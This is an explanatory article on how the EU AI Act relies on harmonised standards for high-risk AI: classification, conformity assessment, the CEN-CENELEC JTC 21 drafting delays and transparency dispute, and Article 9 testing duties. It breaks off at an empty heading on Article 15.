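# Testing, failure analysis and resilience in the EU's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

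## How EU law uses technical standards to regulate high-risk AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from a short list of outright bans, its strictest obligations concern high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants or controls the doors of a lift. A system's provider is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must analyse its risks, test it, and make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.

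The Act states these duties in general terms, without setting a maximum error rate or listing tests that a system must pass. EU legislators left these details to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that private bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a product law. For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC. Following a harmonised standard is optional, but once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of legal acts, providers that follow it gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. By autumn 2026, the Commission had cited one AI standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

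### Which AI systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk, one through product law and the other through a list of uses in Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A system must meet two conditions to count as high-risk through the product route. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an independent body before the product goes on sale. Products covered by the Annex I laws include toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

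A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples of each. An AI system that predicts runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggers a shutdown has a safety purpose. An AI system that times the closing of lift doors and detects obstacles may have no purpose beyond moving people efficiently, but it is also a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. Either system is high-risk only if the pressure equipment or lift it is part of also needs third-party assessment.

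The European Commission illustrates the failure test with a household gas appliance. Software that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. Software that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not, since the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission lists the system's architecture and its "failure modes and effects" as key evidence for this test, so a provider may have to do some failure analysis to find out whether the strict rules apply.

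The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition slightly in July 2026. AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control do not qualify as safety components. Any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, including the combustion software. The regulation also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

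Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* gives these as biometrics, employment, education and training, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and borders, justice and democratic processes, and access to essential public and private services. Biometrics includes remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. Software that analyses job applications comes under employment, which the Commission's draft guidelines interpret broadly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

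A provider can classify a system with a use on the list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance at work, health or behaviour.

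### Essential requirements and the standards that fill them in

The EU divided work between law and standards in this way long before it regulated AI. Early European product directives contained the technical specifications themselves, and member states had to agree on them unanimously, which was slow. In May 1985 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the New Approach. Legislators would agree only on essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and European standards bodies would work out the technical means. In 2008 a package of laws called the New Legislative Framework updated this method, and the AI Act follows the updated version.

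Toy safety shows how the law and technical standards fit together. The law says small children must not be able to choke on parts of a toy. Under the European standard EN 71-1, no loose part of a toy for children under three may fit entirely inside a cylinder of fixed dimensions. A manufacturer can run that test in seconds, and two laboratories will get the same result. The essential requirements for high-risk AI are mainly in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and few of them have an obvious equivalent of the cylinder test.

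A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a European Commission decision that asks the standards bodies for standards and specifies what those standards must cover. *Article 40*, in the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges the Commission to issue requests covering all the requirements for high-risk systems. On its question-and-answer page about AI standards, the Commission lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

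CEN and CENELEC then draft the standards in a joint technical committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors and can point out problems early, but they do not write the text. Once the standards bodies have published a standard, the Commission checks its substance against the Act. If it finds that the standard accurately reflects the legal requirements, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Each cited standard has an annex that shows providers which of the Act's requirements each clause supports.

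The citation gives a standard its legal effect. A standard that has not been cited creates no presumption of conformity under the Act, even if it has been on sale and widely used for years. For example, the European Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it asked for a new European standard instead.

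### What the presumption of conformity is worth

Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to a cited standard also conforms to the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows the quality management standard therefore gains no presumption of conformity with the robustness requirements, and one that follows only part of a standard gains the presumption only for the requirements that part covers.

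The presumption is also rebuttable. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can still show that a system breaches the Act even though its provider followed the standard. According to the European Commission, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity", where otherwise the provider would have to prove it.

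The legal duty is the same without a standard. Article 8 of the Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires every high-risk system to comply with the Act's requirements, taking into account its intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Without a standard, the provider itself must interpret each requirement, choose how to measure whether the system meets it, decide what result is good enough, and defend those choices in the technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance under Article 11. An international standard or a published draft may help justify those choices, but neither gives the provider a presumption of conformity. For a small firm, this work may be the larger part of the cost of compliance, and an authority may later disagree with the threshold the firm chose.

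### Who checks the system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* provides two procedures for systems in Annex III. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system without involving an outside body. Under the other procedure, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

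For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement, the provider uses internal control whether or not a harmonised standard exists.

Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt). If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must do the assessment. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction because it found part of it inadequate, a notified body is needed for the restricted part. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

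The biometric rule works the same way as some older product laws, which let manufacturers of certain products assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards in full. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that this condition ensures proper scrutiny where internal control alone would not be enough. Without a cited standard, a provider assessing itself would set its own criteria and also judge whether it had met them. A cited standard provides criteria that other people wrote and the Commission reviewed.

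That argument applies as much to hiring software as to face recognition, but the Act does not follow it for hiring software. If no standard exists when the rules begin to apply, a provider of hiring software will choose its own test and judge whether its system passes, and the law permits this. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to all or part of the other seven areas, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

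AI systems in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, but the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The maker of a high-risk product may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy manufacturer that has followed every toy standard but has no AI standards to follow must therefore go to a notified body. The quality management standard alone would not be enough, because the Act covers quality management in a separate section from those requirements.

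Either kind of system needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one.

### Common specifications as a fallback

The standards bodies are private and may refuse a request, deliver late or produce an inadequate standard. In these cases, the Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard and encountered one of four problems: no standards body accepted the request, the standards missed the deadline, they did not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or they did not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to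 a standard covering the requirements, and none must be expected within a reasonable period.

Like cited standards, common specifications give a presumption of conformity only for the requirements they cover. They are somewhat less voluntary, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level. Article 40 imposes no such duty on a provider that does not follow a standard. The Commission must consult an advisory forum before adopting common specifications, and must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. A recital of the Act, in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes them as an "exceptional fall back solution".

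### The delay and the other changes of 2026

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the timetable. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) named the lack of harmonised standards among the problems of implementation. The legislators agreed, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

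- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product route.

The European Parliament and Council gave missing standards as one reason for the amended timetable. They also cited delays in common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so if drafting slips further, providers would have to comply in full without the presumption of conformity that the standards would give them.

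Some systems may never come under the Act's high-risk requirements. If a provider lawfully placed a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling further units, and the requirements will apply only if the design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

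The amending regulation did not change Article 41 or the rules in Article 43 for systems in Annex III. Under the amended Article 40, the Commission must request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A new paragraph in Article 42 covers systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If these systems meet the conditions in that law, authorities must treat them as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. In Article 43, the legislators confirmed that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law offers another option. They also allowed notified bodies under existing product laws to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

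The largest change in scope concerns machinery. The European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. A vision system that stops a factory robot when a person enters its cell, one of the Commission's examples in May 2026, will therefore be regulated under machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards or common specifications, conformity with those cited or adopted under the AI Act will give a presumption of conformity under machinery law too, so JTC 21's work still matters to machine builders.

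## Who drafts the standards, and the dispute over who should

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 European countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The 34 include non-EU countries such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other fields. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the two associations set up JTC 21 to write standards on artificial intelligence. Danish Standards, the Danish member, provides the committee's secretariat.

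Most people join JTC 21 by applying to their own country's standards body, which appoints them as experts. The experts draft and debate the text, and the national bodies vote on it. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, publishes the newsletter for outsiders who want to follow the work.

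Five working groups divide up the drafting:

- Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, is preparing a technical report on how the standards fit together.
- Working Group 2, on operational aspects, drafts the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
- Working Group 3, on engineering, drafts those on datasets, bias and the evaluation of computer vision.
- Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, drafts a "trustworthiness framework" in several parts, which include accuracy and robustness.
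- Working Group 5 drafts the cybersecurity standard.

A single product may need standards from several working groups. The provider of a face recognition system, for example, would look to Working Group 2 for risk analysis, Working Group 3 for measuring errors, Working Group 4 for robustness and Working Group 5 for protection against attack. A forum inside Working Group 1 looks for contradictions between the drafts. In late 2025 its members expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps, and were working through concrete examples to see which standard should cover each issue.

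Seven European Commission officials follow this work but have no vote. Five of them are from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The Commission described their role in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the required procedure and matches the Act's requirements.

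### From draft to citation

A standard begins as a working draft that experts in one working group write and revise. The committee then holds an internal ballot, and the working group goes through the comments. In November 2025, Commission officials told JTC 21 that they would also assess each requested standard at this stage, before the public saw it.

Next comes the public enquiry, in which national bodies publish the draft in their own countries and collect comments, including from non-members. The working group normally answers the comments and revises the text, then the national bodies hold a formal vote on whether to adopt it. They must then give the finished European standard the status of a national standard without changing it. Once the standard is published, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

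Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

By autumn 2026, one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had been adopted and cited. Its public enquiry ended on 22 January 2026, and its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that the citation took effect on 14 October.

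Nearly nine months passed between the end of the enquiry and citation. At that pace, a draft would need to finish its enquiry by about mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and quality management may be easier than the other subjects because companies have written standards for it for decades.

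### Missed deadlines and the acceleration of October 2025

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and gave them until 30 April 2025. The experts therefore began work on the requirements while legislators were still negotiating them. In January 2025 the Commission gave notice of a revised request, the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), and in June it replaced the 2023 request with one based on the final text of the Act.

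By then the original deadline had passed. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned of delays but predicted that drafts would enter public enquiry one after another over the summer. No draft entered public enquiry that summer. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reported that two drafts went to internal ballots in June and drew many comments.

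Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The state of the drafts in late 2025 fits that explanation, but it also suggests disagreement. Working Group 2 was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft. The group writing the dataset standard was appealing for contributions. The Commission had asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team was rewriting it. A Commission review in February 2025 had already found problems across the whole set.

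In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry. If the result of the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish.

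The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. It says that CEN and CENELEC used existing rules to shorten the procedure, and that supporters thought the package balanced urgency with transparency. Critics objected that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken the "core principle of consensus".

The changed role of the working groups best illustrates the objection about consensus. Normally an expert who thinks a robustness test is too weak can hold up the draft until her colleagues address the point. Under the October measures, a smaller group writes the text. She can submit a final comment on it, but that group can leave the text unchanged. The boards did consult the organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental groups, and experts from every country can still respond to the enquiry through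 their national bodies.

If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. A consumer group might, for example, point out in the enquiry that a test misses a dangerous kind of failure. If enough national bodies had approved the draft, the standard would be published with that gap, the Commission might cite it, and providers could rely on it until a revision appeared. The Commission could still refuse or restrict the citation, but much would depend on whether its own reviewers took up the comment.

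EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote anyway. The shortcut matters more for the drafts that are further behind, including those on accuracy and robustness.

### Where each standard stood in late 2026

At the Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight, was due to enter enquiry on 23 January 2026. It did not enter enquiry until May, and that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity entered enquiry the same month.

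The work on accuracy and robustness has departed furthest from the plan. In December 2025, Part 2 of the framework covered both, and JTC 21 expected to send it to enquiry on 11 February 2026. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. Both returned on 4 August 2026 as separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Working Group 4 is responsible for both.

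The experts can draw on a combined draft that already existed. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that the Serbian standards institute's comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026. But the projects on the two subjects most central to testing were still the most recently registered in the set, sixteen months before the rules begin to apply.

The split has also left some confusing labels. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract now describes a standard on transparency. In commentary written before the summer of 2026, "prEN 18229-2" probably refers to the old combined draft.

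The table gives the latest stage for each of the main standards. "In development" means the standard was on Luxembourg's July 2026 list of unpublished projects, which does not distinguish early drafts from later ones.

| Standard | Subject | Working group | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 2 | Cited, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 2 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
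| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 5 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 4 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | 4 | In development, July 2026; DIN lists a draft for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 4 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 4 | Project registered 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 4 | Project registered 4 August 2026 |
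| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | 3 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 3 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 3 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 2 | In development, July 2026 |

### The argument against private drafting

The delay has sharpened an older complaint, that a private committee should not be writing these rules at all, or at least not in this way. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying in Brussels, took the complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Its case has three premises:

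1. Harmonised standards have legal effect.
2. The AI standards settle questions about fundamental rights.
3. Private experts draft them under rules of confidentiality.

The group concludes that the Commission is failing to apply the principles that govern EU law-making, such as openness and accountability, to rules that function as law. It wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It asks the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and bring about a better balance of interests on the committee.

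The premise about legal effect rests mainly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (October 2016), arose from a dispute over an Irish building whose floors cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the stone's quality was to be judged partly against a harmonised European standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private body. The Court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference.

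The judges relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, from requesting standards to citing them. So while Corporate Europe Observatory can cite the judgment to show that standards are law, the Commission can answer that they are law only because it supervises them. The Ombudsman later used the Court's phrase "detailed monitoring" and asked the Commission how it met that duty.

The other judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, concerned access to standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards because people must be able to read the law.

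The European Commission accepts that it must now disclose standards that are part of EU law, but says a standard is not part of that law until it is cited, because it has no legal effect before then. Anyone should therefore be able to request EN 18286, cited in October 2026, while the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity remain outside the ruling. The Commission applies the same reasoning to agendas, minutes and experts' contributions, and says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

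That is a fair reading of what the Court decided, but it does not answer the whole complaint. The EU publishes the Commission's legislative proposals and the Parliament's amendments while there is still time to influence them, even though they are not yet law either. Corporate Europe Observatory wants to see how the experts choose the rules, which they have already done by the time a standard is cited. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, noted that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. Whether there can be an overriding public interest in those documents is still an open legal question.

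### Technical choices that affect rights

Harmonised standards for AI differ from most earlier ones because they deal with fundamental rights. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reported that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory called delegating this work to standards bodies "deeply problematic", because standards were for the first time implementing requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. In BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC credited European standardisation with more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but thought it ill-equipped for newer problems such as AI's risks to consumers.

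Bias shows why the technical question is hard to separate from the question of rights. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and its recommendations are right equally often for both groups. The tool treats the groups differently if the measure compares selection rates, but may not if it compares error rates. If the bias standard requires one of these measures, its drafters have taken a position on what equal treatment means, and otherwise they leave that decision to each provider.

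According to the ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, the scope of the draft bias standard includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the employer) do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Read narrowly, that wording would let a company decide in its own specification which differences between groups count as a problem. It describes only part of the scope, and the experts may have changed it since, but a phrase like this could affect job applicants more than many of the technical details around it.

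The Commission replies that the Act has already settled the questions of principle, and that it will check each standard against the Act before citing it. Member states and the Parliament can object afterwards. These checks would probably catch a standard that contradicted the Act. They are less likely to help where the Act allows several answers, as with the two measures of hiring bias. There the experts' choice will usually stand, because the Commission does not think it may replace an acceptable technical solution with one it prefers.

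Private bodies have long made choices of this kind about physical safety. The size of the cylinder in the toy standard reflects a judgement about which objects small children should be protected from. Few people consider that undemocratic, but parents, doctors and manufacturers largely agree that a child should not choke. There is no similar agreement about how to weigh errors that affect one group against errors that affect another, which is a reason to be more careful about who takes part in drafting the standards.

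### Who sits on the committee

It is difficult to find out who drafts the standards. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations, although some of its officials have access to the platform. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work.

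The code of conduct for experts restricts disclosure less than critics sometimes suggest. It commits experts to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, unless those participants agree. This resembles the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Experts and companies may disclose their own involvement, and some do; Oracle, for example, has publicised its part in AI standardisation. But the public has no full list of participants to check such statements against.

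Two sets of figures on the membership of JTC 21 seem to contradict each other. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own Inclusiveness Task Group launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

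Both could be correct, because the questionnaire covered people in the working groups, who are not necessarily the members that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The results also depended on who answered, and the Commission gave no response rate. If trade union experts were more likely than engineers at large companies to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness, the results would overstate the unions' share.

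How "independents" are classified may explain even more. Suppose a committee of 100 people has 45 who work for companies, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 from universities, public authorities and charities. Business has 60% of the members if consultants are counted with it, but the non-business side has 55% if they are counted as independents. A consultant may have no employer with a stake in the standard but still earn a living from clients who have one, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

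The questionnaire results are behind a login on the committee's platform, so outsiders cannot check how the task group sorted people. The Commission says it has no official statistics of its own. The available evidence does not show which side has the majority, and publishing the affiliations would settle much of the argument.

It would still be hard to judge influence from a headcount. At a January 2026 CEN-CENELEC seminar for committee officers, a presentation on the ETUC's experience described taking part as affordable only for "professional" standardisers (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Votes go through the national bodies, and the ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34 countries. It has a right to give a formal opinion on drafts, which the presentation called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". A large company with offices across Europe can seek places for its staff through several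 national bodies and pay those staff to attend every meeting.

To correct the imbalance, EU law provides funding for four organisations that represent weaker interests. ANEC speaks for consumers, the ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. On average, the Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. The money has to cover work on standards for everything from toys to construction, as well as AI.

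These organisations have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs Working Group 2, which drafts the risk management standard. The ETUC leads the Inclusiveness Task Group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly observes. Equinet, 5Rights and Algorithm Audit are also active, though the regulation gives them no such standing.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that drafting the standards requires people who know how AI systems are built, and that the companies that will use the standards have good reason to help write them. It also rejects the rules for its expert groups as a model for JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and a similar rule in JTC 21 would exclude anyone working for an AI provider.

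This is a strong reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but a committee can still publish who employs its members without excluding any of them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern makes sense for draft standards, which people might read instead of buying the final version, but it is hard to see how it applies to a list of names and employers.

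### The Ombudsman's decision

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) on 26 September 2025 into whether the Commission was doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. She could not investigate CEN and CENELEC because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private associations.

In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the technical content that the standards bodies produce. Its reply of February 2026 partly retreated from that position, saying that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. While the standards are being drafted, it receives a progress report every six months, which must cover the participation of small firms and societal groups. It has chosen to have its own staff review the finished standards, although it can use outside consultants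 for harmonised standards.

The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The October 2025 measures weakened this step, which is the main chance for people outside the committee to affect a standard.

Ombudsman staff inspected documents, and in April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work but left important questions about transparency unanswered. She asked for a meeting to discuss which legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents.

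The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's central accusation. In her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, the term for an institution's failure to act properly. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase the participation of civil society.

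It did better on transparency. Anjinho stressed that openness matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office, the European Ombudsman, announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow suggestions, and the Commission has limited power over how private associations run their meetings. But the Commission has some leverage because it writes the standardisation requests and finances part of the system.

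The Commission could also take over the drafting by adopting common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps that late standards would leave, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Commission drafting would make political responsibility clearer, but it would still require technical expertise, which the Commission had identified as the main shortage in JTC 21.

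### The proposal for a new standardisation regulation

Many of these rules come from Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation in general. An evaluation that the Commission published in June 2025 found that the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still faced long procedures, high costs and uneven access at national level. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed on 7 October 2026 a Commission proposal to repeal and replace the regulation. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which works on open technology policy.

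The Commission wants the new system to work faster and to give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims can conflict. When JTC 21 tried to save time in October 2025, it moved work from open groups to a small one, and small organisations are the least able to keep up when deadlines shorten.

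In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, called for easier public access to standards and clearer governance of technical committees. It also wants standards to stay out of workers' rights, working conditions and collective bargaining. This separation would be difficult to maintain for AI, because a standard on bias or human oversight in hiring software affects working life even if its wording is technical.

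The Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposal, and they can change it. Unless they move unusually fast, JTC 21 will finish most of the current AI standards under the 2012 regulation.

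## What the law and the Commission's request require the standards to contain

The AI Act and the Commission's standardisation request determine what the AI standards must contain. Both texts are fairly detailed about how a provider must manage risk and what evidence it must keep, but neither gives a figure for how accurate, robust or secure a system must be.

### Risk management and testing in Article 9

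Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a provider must run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The process has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
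3. Evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks identified at the start.

The provider must address the risks of misuse as well as those of intended use. The wording on measures, read alone, covers only the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as is technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated in the whole process, which include those of misuse.

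The duty extends only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Few risks fall outside that limit, because providing information counts as a way to reduce risk. For example, the maker of an AI system that detects obstacles between lift doors cannot control the lighting in every building, but it can tell installers how much light the camera needs.

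Article 9 also sets an order of preference for managing risks. The provider should first eliminate risks through design, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgement or on what scale.

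Under Article 9, testing helps the provider choose the right risk measures and must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider can test at any suitable point in development but must test before release. It may also test in real-world conditions under separate rules.

The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity measured, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit expressed as a rate or probability. The lift-door provider might measure how often its system fails to notice a hand, and decide before testing that it may miss no more than one hand in 10,000. If the test then finds three misses in 10,000, the system has failed, and the provider cannot raise the limit to five to make it pass. But Article 9 might have let the provider choose five at the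 outset, provided it could show that five was appropriate for a lift door.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For the lift doors, this affects the choice of test data, because a system tested only on adult hands may miss a small child's.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

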